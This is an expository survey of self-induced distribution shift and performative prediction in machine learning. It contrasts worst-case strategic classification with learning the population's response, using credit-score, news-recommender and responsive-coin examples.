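# Self-induced distribution shift: planning for the worst case or learning the response

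## How a deployed system changes its own data

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in a machine learning system's incoming data caused by the system's own outputs. Standard machine learning assumes that future examples will come from the same source as the past examples used to fit the model, whatever the model predicts. This assumption is reasonably safe for a model that sorts photographs of galaxies, since its predictions don't affect the galaxies. It is less safe for a model that makes predictions about people, because they may react to the predictions, as do the banks, schools and platforms that act on them.

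Designers who accept that a deployed system changes its own data disagree about how to plan for the change. Some choose the model that performs best under the most damaging response they consider possible. Others assume the response follows a regular pattern, estimate that pattern from data and plan for it. Both groups use mostly the same terms, and two examples, a lender's credit score and a news recommender, are enough to introduce them.

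### A credit score and a news page

A bank's predictions about which applicants will default can be self-fulfilling. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) explain that the bank charges a high-risk applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) add in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that customers may also change their payment patterns because a model is scoring them, and the correlations in the bank's old records then stop holding.

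Borrowers react modestly to their credit scores. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran a field experiment with 406,994 customers of the American student lender Sallie Mae, which had just begun to show customers their FICO score, a credit score commonly used by US lenders. A randomly chosen group, roughly nine-tenths of the total, received quarterly emails with a link to the updated score. After a year, these borrowers were 0.7 percentage points less likely than the rest to have an account 30 or more days overdue, a relative fall of 4 percent, and their scores were 0.7 points higher. Only about a third of them ever looked at the score. Among those who looked because of the emails, the estimated effects were a drop of 9.0 percentage points in late payment and a gain of 8.2 points in the score. Knowing the score thus changed both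 the record a lender uses to predict repayment and repayment itself. But every borrower faced the same scoring formula, so a lender choosing between formulas cannot learn from the experiment how people would respond to a different one.

On a news site, the response shows up in clicks. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, worked with a major German outlet for more than 20 weeks. Visitors were randomly shown either the editors' homepage or a version in which an algorithm filled the fourth slot with the article the visitor was most likely to click. Clicks on that slot rose by about 4 percent. Readers' clicks also became concentrated in fewer news categories, and this effect grew, after a lag, with repeated visits. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, found the reverse at the Norwegian newspaper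 Aftenposten, where a personalised algorithm supplied 20 percent of the ranking score. Over a month, readers there opened a wider variety of articles and favoured the most popular ones less. The two tests used different algorithms and different measures of variety, and a month may be too short to catch an effect that builds over repeated visits. Even so, knowing only that a site was personalised would not have been enough to predict the direction of the response.

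A recommender changes its own data when it is retrained on the clicks its recommendations produced. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, traced this process on a short-video platform. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a randomly chosen group of users a feed that boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their overall use by 2.18 percent, and the increase outlasted the campaign by several weeks. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. In their account, the boost generated the missing clicks, the next update gave related videos more weight, and the feed stayed changed after the boost ended. The random assignment establishes that the boost increased use, but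 the explanation is less certain because it rests on patterns in the platform's logs that are consistent with it.

### Which changes the system has caused

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash-prediction model that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The model did not cause the snow, so this shift is external. If a model instead warns drivers of imminent collisions and they brake, the shift is self-induced, because the warning prevents the crashes the model predicted. The designer wanted this result, so self-induced shift is not a fault in itself.

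A single log usually mixes the two. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of records from a mobile news app, including 17,512 clicks. Readers reached many of the articles through headline modules, category tabs, search or notifications rather than the recommendation lists. The logged lists contained the clicked article 11.29 percent of the time, against 9.13 percent for a baseline that Park drew from the same day's candidate articles. These lists record what the app made available, not what appeared on screen, so the figures do not show how many clicks the recommender caused. But a designer who attributed every change in such a log to the recommender could badly overestimate the response.

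Either kind of shift can be covariate shift or concept shift. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), where x is what the system has on record about a case, meaning that different people or items appear. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), where y is the outcome the system has to predict, meaning that the same people behave differently. Krueger and colleagues point out that inflammatory stories in a news recommender may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, which is covariate shift. If exposure to a false story makes a reader more inclined to believe it, and so more interested in such stories later, that is concept shift. Either change can raise the recommender's measured accuracy without improving its predictions for the original readers.

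The sleep-reminder campaign illustrates the difference between covariate shift and concept shift. Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that users had always liked celebrity videos and the platform just began to show them more of these videos. That is covariate shift if x describes the video as well as the viewer. If the campaign had created the taste, it would have been concept shift, but the total hours of viewing could have been the same.

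### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020, together with the mathematics that most later work uses. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence such as "I promise" that performs an act instead of describing one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the underlying worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after publication. On a plot of outcome against forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, an unbroken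 curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

For a machine learning model, let θ stand for the parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on a data point z. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear once the model with those parameters is in use. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

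PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

In this formula, the model's parameters affect the risk through both the predictions and the data. A designer can therefore lower the risk by predicting the present data better or by changing the data so that it is easier to predict. Ordinary machine learning uses only the first method, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "learning"; they call the second "steering".

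The optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model θ* instead has the lowest expected loss of any model on data drawn from D(θ*), the distribution that θ* itself produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A designer can check for stability by fitting a new model to the data already in hand and comparing the two models. Optimality is much harder to check because it depends on the data that undeployed models would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber, in which nothing one hears contradicts one's beliefs, although better beliefs may be available.

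Stability and optimality do not imply each other, and a stable model may not exist. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast θ is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the resulting data would move any forecast above one half to 0 and any other forecast to 1, so no forecast is stable. Under squared error, the optimal forecast is one half. Even when a stable model exists, repeated retraining may not reach it.

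Most results in the field need some limit on how strongly the data react. The usual one is sensitivity. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖₂.

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When ε = 0, the data do not depend on the model. When ε is small, similar models produce similar data. The bound limits only the size of the response, which may help or hurt. The bound can also fail. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can have a large effect on the outcome.

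### Responses with memory

Perdomo and colleagues define the distribution map so that the same model must produce the same data whenever it is deployed. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj object that history often matters. For example, how hard it is for a loan applicant to look creditworthy depends on the applicant's finances before the bank changed its criteria. They therefore let the new distribution depend on both the previous distribution and the model, through a transition map, d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

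In their simplest example the population moves part of the way towards its full response in each round:

d_t = (1 − δ)d_{t−1} + δD(θ_t).

With δ = 0.7, a value from one of their simulations, 70 percent of the data reflect a new model after one round, 91 percent after two and about 97 percent after three. A designer who measures the response after a single round will underestimate it, and may then mistake the rest of the response for external shift. In another of their examples, news of a new model reaches some groups later than others, so the data keep changing for several rounds under the same model.

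A lasting effect does not by itself prove that users' behaviour depends on what they experienced earlier. According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had changed by the time the sleep-reminder boost ended. Users were therefore responding to a new model, and a map without memory, in which behaviour depends only on the current model, would also predict new behaviour.

### What "adversarial" and "stochastic" mean

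Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "adversarial", which has three meanings. In everyday use it describes a hostile responder who gains from the system's mistakes, such as a spammer who rewords messages to get past a filter. Kehrenberg and colleagues show that a distribution map can represent such attacks. It can also represent people with no hostile intent. A loan applicant, for example, wants approval and does not care whether the bank's model is accurate. The change that most helps the applicant may make the model less accurate. If that change is paying bills on time, it may instead make the applicant a better risk.

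In worst-case design the adversary exists only in the designer's calculation. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, consider a designer who must commit to a single classifier without knowing how costly it is for people to change their features. The designer writes down an uncertainty set C of cost functions that seem plausible, and picks the classifier β that solves

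min over β of max over c in C of R(β, c),

where R(β, c) is the expected loss when people respond under cost c. The people in this model pursue their own interest under one true cost function, and none of them is trying to bring about the maximum. The maximum is a way of coping with the designer's ignorance. It protects the designer only if the true cost lies inside the set.

Online learning is the study of models that a learner updates round by round, on data that may arrive in any sequence. In Farina and Perdomo's version, the learner picks θ_t, and then "Nature", knowing that choice, picks the loss function for the round. An algorithm has no regret if, whatever Nature picks, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Because Nature may be malicious, indifferent or helpful, Farina and Perdomo can prove results about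 responding populations without assuming how people respond. However, the guarantee only compares the learner with other models on the data that arrived, and those models would have brought about different data if deployed.

The meanings of "adversary" are easily confused. Brown and colleagues use the word for the environment in their framework, although that environment follows a fixed transition map and has no aims.

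"Stochastic", the usual opposite, means here that the response follows a fixed law that a designer can estimate, even if single outcomes are random. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, use such a law by deploying a range of models, recording the data that follow each one, and fitting a response model, which is an estimate of the distribution map. The two approaches differ mostly in how much the designer knows about the response and how many times the designer can deploy, rather than in the kind of population they assume. The people in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model, for example, obey a fixed law, which the designer could try to learn if more than one deployment were possible. Farina and Perdomo also assume a fixed distribution map, but run algorithms built for arbitrary sequences on the data from it.

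### A coin that responds to its forecast

An example adapted from Lin and Zrnic is small enough to work by hand. A forecaster announces a number θ between 0 and 1. An event then happens (z = 1) with probability 0.5 + μθ; otherwise z = 0. The number μ, between −0.5 and 0.5, measures how the event's probability responds to the forecast. A higher forecast makes the event more likely if μ is positive and less likely if μ is negative. Lin and Zrnic consider only positive μ and add a term ηθ² to the probability, which this version omits.

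The loss is the squared error (z − θ)². It equals (1 − θ)² if the event happens and θ² if it does not, so the performative risk is

R(θ, μ) = (0.5 + μθ)(1 − θ)² + (0.5 − μθ)θ² = 0.5 − θ + θ² + μθ(1 − 2θ).

This response is stochastic and has no memory. Its sensitivity is the absolute value of μ, because changing the forecast by 0.1 changes the probability of the event by 0.1 times μ.

A forecaster who ignores the feedback treats the coin as fair, setting μ to zero and minimising 0.5 − θ + θ², which gives θ = 0.5. The coin may not be fair. For example, with μ = 0.2, the event happens 60 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.5. But the risk of that forecast is 0.25 whatever μ is, because it is off by 0.5 whichever way the coin falls. Whether a small move away from 0.5 lowers or raises the risk depends on the sign of μ. A forecast of 0.6 has a risk of 0.236 if μ is 0.2 and 0.284 if μ is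 −0.2. Later sections give the forecast that each approach would choose.

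## The case for planning against the worst response

Worst-case design suits designers who cannot test models on people to learn how they respond. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give several examples. Repeated deployment may be too costly or technically impossible, as in financial regulation. Experimenting on people may be unethical, as in educational testing. A vaccination campaign during an epidemic has to work at once, and a single bad round in environmental conservation could be very harmful.

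Most methods for handling an unknown response need many rounds of deploying a model, recording how people react, and adjusting the model. Their guarantees limit the total loss over all rounds, so early rounds can be very bad if later ones make up for them. Better decisions in later years don't help the students whom a school wrongly rejected in the first year. A worst-case designer wants to limit the loss of the one model that is deployed, and accepts weaker results under milder responses to do so.

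### From spam filters to unknown costs

Early research on the problem dealt with opponents who really were hostile. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. In its simplest test, the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message to make it look legitimate. A standard filter, naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word separately, missed 94 of 481 spam messages when the spammer changed nothing and all 481 once the spammer added words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimates how likely a spammer is to have produced each incoming message by disguising another one, and this filter missed 93.

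This success depended on modeling the spammer correctly. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs and pay-offs, and their simulated spammer behaved exactly as they had assumed when designing the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Dalvi and colleagues expected that in practice each side would have only a rough guess about the other, and left that case to future work.

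A designer of an email filter who doesn't know what the opponent wants can plan for the worst case, an opponent who wants to maximize the filter's loss. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) reviewed several classifiers built on this assumption and found it often too pessimistic. A fraudster wants to make money and gains nothing when a filter blocks a legitimate email. The researchers tested filters on later email from four collections, split into 80 test periods. A filter designed for a purely destructive opponent did significantly better than a standard support vector machine in 50 periods and worse in 8. Compared with a filter designed for senders who just want their messages delivered, it did better in 9 and worse in 48.

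Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld avoid this objection because they assume that people want approval, and take the worst case only over how much it costs people to change their features, which the designer doesn't know.

Statisticians use a similar method, distributionally robust optimisation, for other kinds of shift. The designer picks a set U of data distributions and chooses the model with the smallest expected loss under the worst of them:

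min over θ of max over Q in U of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from Q.

Typically, U contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. For self-induced shift, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld build U from the plausible cost functions. Each cost function c implies a distribution map D_c, so the set for a model θ contains D_c(θ) for every plausible c. This set contains only changes that people would have a reason to make. The difficulty is that the set changes whenever the designer changes the model.

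### Costs, reach and the uncertainty set

The classifiers in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone whose score is high enough. A person facing rejection will change their features if doing so wins approval and costs less than approval is worth. The cost depends on a matrix Σ. In the simplest case Σ has a positive number aᵢ for each feature i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and changing the features by amounts v₁, …, v_d costs

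√(a₁v₁² + … + a_d v_d²).

A large aᵢ makes feature i hard to change. Numbers off the diagonal represent how changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change.

Let b be the most that a person would pay, on this scale, for approval. The largest amount that the person can add to their score, or their reach, is then

k = b√(β₁²/a₁ + … + β_d²/a_d),

where βᵢ is the weight on feature i. The square root in this formula is called the dual norm of β. A classifier that puts a lot of weight on cheap features gives people a long reach.

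If the designer knows the reach, k, strategic behaviour doesn't reduce accuracy, because the designer can raise the cut-off by k. Everyone who would have passed the old cut-off can get to the new one, and nobody else can, so the same people get approved. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore argue that models with known costs leave out the hard part of the problem, which is that designers usually don't know how people will respond.

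The uncertainty set C gives a range for each cost. For instance, a lender might be confident that a₁ lies between 1 and 4. The guarantee still holds if the true cost later changes, as long as it stays in C. A wider set is more likely to contain the true cost, but the lender must then guard against more possibilities and so can guarantee less.

### Why one good guess may fail

Planning for a single best estimate of how far people can shift their scores can fail when the estimate is wrong. Suppose that every loan applicant who would repay has a score of 61, and every applicant who would default has a score of 59. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points without changing whether they will repay. A cut-off of 70 then separates the groups perfectly, because the first group can reach 71 and the second only 69. But if applicants can really add only 5 points, those who would repay reach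 only 66, and the bank rejects them all. If the bank instead assumes that applicants can add 5 points, it might set the cut-off at 65, and every future defaulter can pass if the true limit is 10.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove a general version of this result, their Theorem 3.1. For any two costs c₁ and c₂ with different matrices, and any number p between 0 and one half, there is a population in which one classifier makes no errors under c₁ and another makes no errors under c₂. But every classifier that is perfect under c₁ has an error rate of p under c₂, and every classifier that is perfect under c₂ has an error rate of 1 − p under c₁. (The published theorem has c₂ in place of the final c₁, but the proof makes clear that this is a misprint.) In the bank example, p is the share of applicants who would repay. If that share is 10 percent, a bank that assumes a reach of 5 when the true reach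 is 10 approves everyone and is wrong about 90 percent of them.

The theorem applies however small the difference between the two costs, but only because Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld choose the population to suit that difference. The gap between the two groups' scores has to be smaller than the error in the reach. In the bank example, the gap is 2 points and the error is 5. If the groups had scored 70 and 50, a cut-off of 70 would have worked with either reach. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every population, but it doesn't show that most populations are this sensitive to the error.

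The example also shows why it isn't safe to assume that people can move further than they do. A designer might deliberately underestimate every cost, thinking it cautious to expect too much gaming. In the example, a bank that assumes a reach of 10 when the true reach is 5 turns away every good applicant. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that some strategic behaviour helps the designer. A qualified person with weak features who makes the effort to pass is no longer wrongly rejected. A cut-off set too high prevents this, so the most damaging cost in the set may be the one under which people move least.

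Theorem 3.2 concerns a more ordinary population. Half the people are qualified and half are not, and each group's features follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ in every direction. Let m be the distance from the centre of either group to the midpoint between them. Let s be the designer's error about the reach, with the classifier's weights scaled to have length 1. Planning for the wrong cost then raises the error rate by

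Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − s)/σ) + Φ((m + s)/σ)],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The mistake shifts the cut-off by s, towards the centre of one group and away from the other. Errors rise in the first group and fall in the second, and the rise is larger because more people are near the centre of a group than in its tail.

In this population, small mistakes about the reach raise the error rate only slightly. With m = 2σ, a designer who knows the reach has an error rate of 2.3 percent. The rate rises to 2.5 percent if the designer is wrong about the reach by 0.2σ, to 8 percent if wrong by σ, and to 25 percent if wrong by 2σ.

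A small error in the estimated cost can produce a large error in the estimated reach, because the formula for the reach divides by the costs. Suppose b = 1 and the classifier uses a single feature with a weight of 1. If the true cost is 1 and the designer's estimate is 1.03, the true reach is 1 and the estimated reach is 0.985. If the true cost is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.04, the designer is again off by 0.03, but the true reach is 10 and the estimated reach is 5. Errors about low-cost features therefore matter most, especially if the two groups differ strongly on those features, since the classifier will then give them a lot of weight.

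Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude that even a minuscule error in the estimated cost can do substantial damage. In their plots, the excess error rate climbs towards one half as the number of features grows. But this requires some features to cost almost nothing to change. If a designer underestimates every cost by 1 percent, the estimated reach is off by only about half a percent. For s to be as large as m, people would need to be able to raise their scores by about 200 times m. Theorem 3.2 is therefore usually of little concern to a designer with estimates that good. It matters more for someone who has never seen people respond and could easily be wrong by a factor of four, as in the example with the cheap feature.

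### Finding the worst-case classifier

Error rates are hard to minimise directly because they jump whenever a small change in the classifier alters somebody's result. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use a more manageable substitute, the strategic hinge loss. For a person with features x, true class y (1 if qualified, −1 if not) and reach k, it is

max{0, 1 − y(β·x + k)}.

Here β·x is the person's score before any change, and approval requires a score of at least zero. A longer reach raises the loss for unqualified people and lowers it for qualified ones. The average loss is never smaller than the error rate, so a limit on the loss is also a limit on the error rate.

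The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the classifier fixed and finds the cost in C that gives the highest average loss. A cost matrix may contain many numbers, but they affect the loss only through the reach, so the algorithm just searches a range of values of k. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's procedure sorts the training examples and checks the values of k at which the slope of the average loss changes. Checking the two ends of the range would be enough, because each person's loss is a convex function of k (its graph never bends downwards), and the average of such functions is highest at one end. The worst cost therefore lets people move either as far or as little as the set allows.

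In the second step, the algorithm adjusts the classifier slightly to lower its loss under that cost. It then finds the worst cost again, because the new classifier may have a different one. These small steps reliably reach the best classifier only if the loss is also convex in β. The loss for qualified people is not convex in β, because the reach enters it with a minus sign.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld solve this with dual-norm regularisation, which adds a penalty of λk to the loss. They prove that the penalised loss is convex for any cost matrix whenever λ is at least the share of qualified people. The penalty discourages the classifier from relying on features that are easy to change. A more common penalty, on the overall size of the weights, would have to be very large to work when some features are easy to change. The drawback of either penalty is that the algorithm finds the best classifier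 for the penalised loss, which may not be the best for the original loss.

After T repetitions, the classifier's worst-case loss on the training data exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times 1/√T. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many repetitions. The repetitions use stored data and don't require deploying the classifier, so they expose nobody to a bad model. Having only n training examples adds a further error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For the most common cost functions, the 1/√T rate does not get worse as the number of features grows. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also give a version for very large datasets, which uses random batches of examples and a finite list of costs and has almost the same rate.

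Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe their work as entirely theoretical, so it offers no evidence about how large the benefit would be in practice. They assume that people respond rationally. They do not establish what happens if the true cost lies outside C, but they conjecture that the guarantee would weaken gradually. The hinge loss can also be much higher than the error rate, so the classifier with the best guaranteed loss may not have the lowest worst-case error rate.

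### When the classifier changes the costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld fix the set C in advance, but a decision rule can change what it costs later applicants to respond. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of colleges that made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell in the following years, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

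In their model, a college knows this year's costs Σ₀ and chooses a rule β, knowing that it will choose another rule β′ next year. It solves

min over β of [R(β, Σ₀) + max over Σ in C(β) of min over β′ of R(β′, Σ)],

where R is the average strategic hinge loss and C(β) is the set of costs that might follow from this year's rule. The last minimum is there because the college will see next year's costs before it has to choose β′.

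Alhanouti and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on real statistics about SAT scores and extracurricular activities. A college that ignored its effect on the cost of gaming misclassified an average of 25.9 out of 100 applicants in the first year and 23.7 in the second. A college that planned for the effect misclassified 26.8 in the first year and 7.4 in the second. Its first rule had raised the cost of gaming, and 2.5 applicants changed their features in the second year, compared with 18.3 at the other college.

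This is a large improvement, but the researchers specified how costs react to the rule and drew the second-year costs from the same set that the planning college was guarding against. The simulation therefore shows how much a correct uncertainty set helps, but provides little evidence about protection when the set is wrong. The other college adjusted its second rule to the new costs once they were known, but chose its first rule without considering how it would affect them. Much of the gain may thus come from anticipating the effect at all, rather than from preparing for its worst version.

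### The worst-case forecast for the coin

The responsive coin makes the reasoning easy to check. Suppose the forecaster knows only that μ, the strength of the response, is between 0.1 and 0.3. The risk of a forecast θ is

R(θ, μ) = 0.5 − θ + θ² + μθ(1 − 2θ).

Only the last term contains μ. If θ is above 0.5, then 1 − 2θ is negative, so a smaller μ means a higher risk and the worst case is μ = 0.1. If θ is below 0.5, the worst case is μ = 0.3. Above 0.5 the forecaster therefore minimises

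R(θ, 0.1) = 0.5 − 0.9θ + 0.8θ².

The slope, −0.9 + 1.6θ, is zero at θ = 0.5625, where the risk is 0.247. Forecasts of 0.5 or less have a worst-case risk of at least 0.25, so 0.5625 minimizes the worst-case risk. If μ is larger than 0.1, the risk of this forecast falls below the guaranteed 0.247, to 0.240 at μ = 0.2 and 0.233 at μ = 0.3.

A forecaster who guessed that μ was 0.3 would announce 0.875, the best forecast for that value. If μ were 0.1, the risk would be 0.325, much worse than the 0.25 they could get by ignoring the feedback and announcing 0.5.

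The worst-case forecast improves on that 0.25 only slightly, and only because the forecaster knows that μ is positive. If μ could be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.3, the worst-case forecast would be 0.5, the same forecast made by someone who ignores the feedback. If the forecaster assumed a range of 0.1 to 0.3 but μ was really −0.2, the forecast of 0.5625 would have a risk of 0.268, which is above the guaranteed 0.247 and worse than ignoring the feedback.

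## The case for learning how the data respond

A designer who can deploy several models, one after another, can learn how people respond instead of planning for the worst response. People's reactions to the first few models are evidence about how they will react to the next one. The designer can use this evidence to look for the optimal model, the one with the lowest performative risk.

Lin and Zrnic argue for learning how the data respond by using an explicit model of the response. They accept that every simple model of social behaviour is partly wrong. But a designer can fit a simple model to a modest amount of data, and they argue that even a flawed model can do far better than none if it is not too far from the truth.

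### Searching by trial and error

In the simplest search, the designer treats the population as a black box, deploying a model, measuring its loss, and trying another. In derivative-free optimisation, for example, the designer deploys slightly altered versions of the current model and moves in whichever direction reduced the loss. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it.

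Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that a designer learns more from a deployment than a gambler learns from a play. The gambler sees only a pay-out. The designer sees the data, and can calculate what loss any other model θ′ would have had on them. The remaining uncertainty is how the data would have changed under θ′, and sensitivity limits that change:

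|PR(θ′) − E[ℓ(z; θ′)]| ≤ Lε‖θ − θ′‖, with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ is the deployed model, ε is the sensitivity, and L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

In the responsive coin example, suppose the forecaster announces 0.5 many times and the event happens 60 percent of the time. On those data, a forecast of 0 would have a risk of 0.6. The strength of the response, μ, is at most 0.5 in either direction, so announcing 0 instead of 0.5 could lower the event's probability by at most 0.25. The risk of announcing 0 is therefore at least 0.35. A forecast of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25, so the forecaster can rule out 0 without trying it.

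Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm repeats this reasoning in phases. In each phase, it deploys a grid of models spread across those not yet ruled out, then discards every model whose lowest possible risk is clearly above the best model's highest possible risk. It then halves its margin of error for the next phase and uses a finer grid. The designer has to supply an upper limit on the sensitivity in advance.

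They measure the cost of the search by its regret, the total performative risk of the deployed models minus what the optimal model would have incurred. After T deployments, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2)).

The number d is at most the number of parameters in the model, and smaller if few models come close to the optimum. When the data barely respond, ε is near zero and the second term disappears, because one deployment reveals almost everything about the others. A standard bandit method would still have to try many models.

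When the response is substantial, the search is so slow that few lenders could run it on their borrowers. The final model's excess risk, meaning its performative risk minus that of the optimal model, shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)), where T is the number of deployments and d is the number of parameters. With d = 10, halving the excess risk takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. Lin and Zrnic quote the rate as n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of observations. At that rate, halving the excess risk still takes about 2,000 times as many observations.

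### Responses in proportion to the model

The search is much faster if the designer knows the general form of the response. In a location family, the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters:

z = z₀ + Mθ,

where z₀ is a random draw from a fixed distribution and M is an unknown matrix. For instance, if an extra 0.1 of weight on savings leads applicants to show 50 euros more in savings, an extra 0.2 leads them to show 100 euros more.

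For location families, Jagadeesan and colleagues estimate M from all the data so far and find which other values remain plausible. They then deploy the model with the lowest risk under the most favourable of those values, whereas worst-case design plans for the least favourable. Optimism makes sense because a disappointing result narrows the range of plausible values, and the designer can try again. The regret over T rounds grows like √T, so halving the average excess risk takes only about four times as many rounds. Extra parameters multiply the regret but don't change the exponent of T.

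Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two other methods that use the form of the response. John Miller, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic showed that, for location families and a suitably curved loss, the performative risk is convex. A designer who has estimated the response can then find the optimal model by adjusting it step by step to lower that risk. Zachary Izzo, Lexing Ying and James Zou developed performative gradient descent, which also works for other forms of response. Ordinary training adjusts a model according to how its loss would change on fixed data. Their method adds an estimate of how the data would change, so it aims for the optimal model instead of a stable one.

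### Fitting a response model first

Lin and Zrnic's plug-in method separates learning the response from choosing the final model. The designer first deploys a varied set of randomly chosen models. To model the response, the designer chooses a family of possible distribution maps D_β, which differ only in their parameters β, and finds the estimate β̂ that best fits the data from these deployments. The designer then calculates which model would have the lowest performative risk if D_β̂ were the true map. This calculation requires no further deployments, because the designer can simulate as much data from D_β̂ as necessary.

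A response model can be very simple. In one of Lin and Zrnic's examples, a fraction β of outcomes match the prediction, and the rest follow the same pattern as before deployment. The designer then has to estimate only β, which is 0 if predictions have no effect and 1 if they are always self-fulfilling.

The method can go wrong because the designer has too little data or because no member of the family matches the true response. Let β* be the value that the estimate would approach with unlimited data, and let PR_β(θ) be the performative risk calculated from D_β. Lin and Zrnic define

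misspecification error = the largest value, over all θ, of |PR_β*(θ) − PR(θ)|,

statistical error = the largest value, over all θ, of |PR_β*(θ) − PR_β̂(θ)|.

They prove that the excess risk of the chosen model is at most

2(misspecification error + statistical error).

For every model, the calculated risk differs from the true risk by at most the sum of the two errors. The chosen model has the lowest calculated risk, so the optimal model's calculated risk is at least as high. The chosen model's true risk may be higher than calculated by up to that sum, and the optimal model's may be lower than calculated by up to the same amount. The chosen model's true risk therefore exceeds the optimal model's by at most twice the sum.

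The statistical error shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, because the designer is estimating a fixed list of numbers and the random errors in the n observations partly cancel out. Polling four times as many voters makes a poll twice as precise for the same reason. If a small change in β changes the predicted data only slightly, the error in the calculated risk shrinks at the same rate. Trial and error is slower because the designer has to explore the performative risk itself, which may have many peaks and valleys.

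More data do not reduce the misspecification error. Suppose that 95 percent of people respond as the fitted model predicts and the rest behave arbitrarily. With a loss between 0 and 1, the misspecification error is at most 0.05, so the excess risk could be as high as 0.1 even with unlimited data. That is enough to double the error rate of a classifier that would otherwise be wrong 10 percent of the time. The other 5 percent could also distort the fit, making the response model wrong about everyone.

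### The plug-in forecast for the coin

For the responsive coin, suppose the forecaster knows that the event has probability 0.5 + μθ but does not know μ. The forecaster announces random numbers between 0 and 1, records what happens, and estimates μ by least squares. The slope of the risk is

−1 + 2θ + μ − 4μθ,

which is zero at

θ = (1 − μ)/(2 − 4μ).

If μ is above one third, this formula gives a number above 1, and the best forecast is 1.

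With μ = 0.2, the plug-in forecast approaches 0.667 as the data accumulate. Its risk is 0.233, compared with 0.25 for a forecast that ignores the feedback and 0.240 for the worst-case forecast of 0.5625. The plug-in forecast is slightly too high, since the event then happens 63.3 percent of the time, but it still has the lowest risk because a higher forecast makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict.

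The random forecasts used to learn μ have an average risk of 0.30, which is 0.05 more than the risk of always announcing 0.5. The optimal forecast later improves on 0.5 by only 0.017 per round, so it takes about three later rounds to make up for each random forecast. After 100 random forecasts, the estimate of μ is typically off by about 0.08. A forecaster who estimates μ as 0.28 announces 0.818, which has a risk of 0.247 and loses most of the benefit. After 10,000 random forecasts, the typical error is 0.008.

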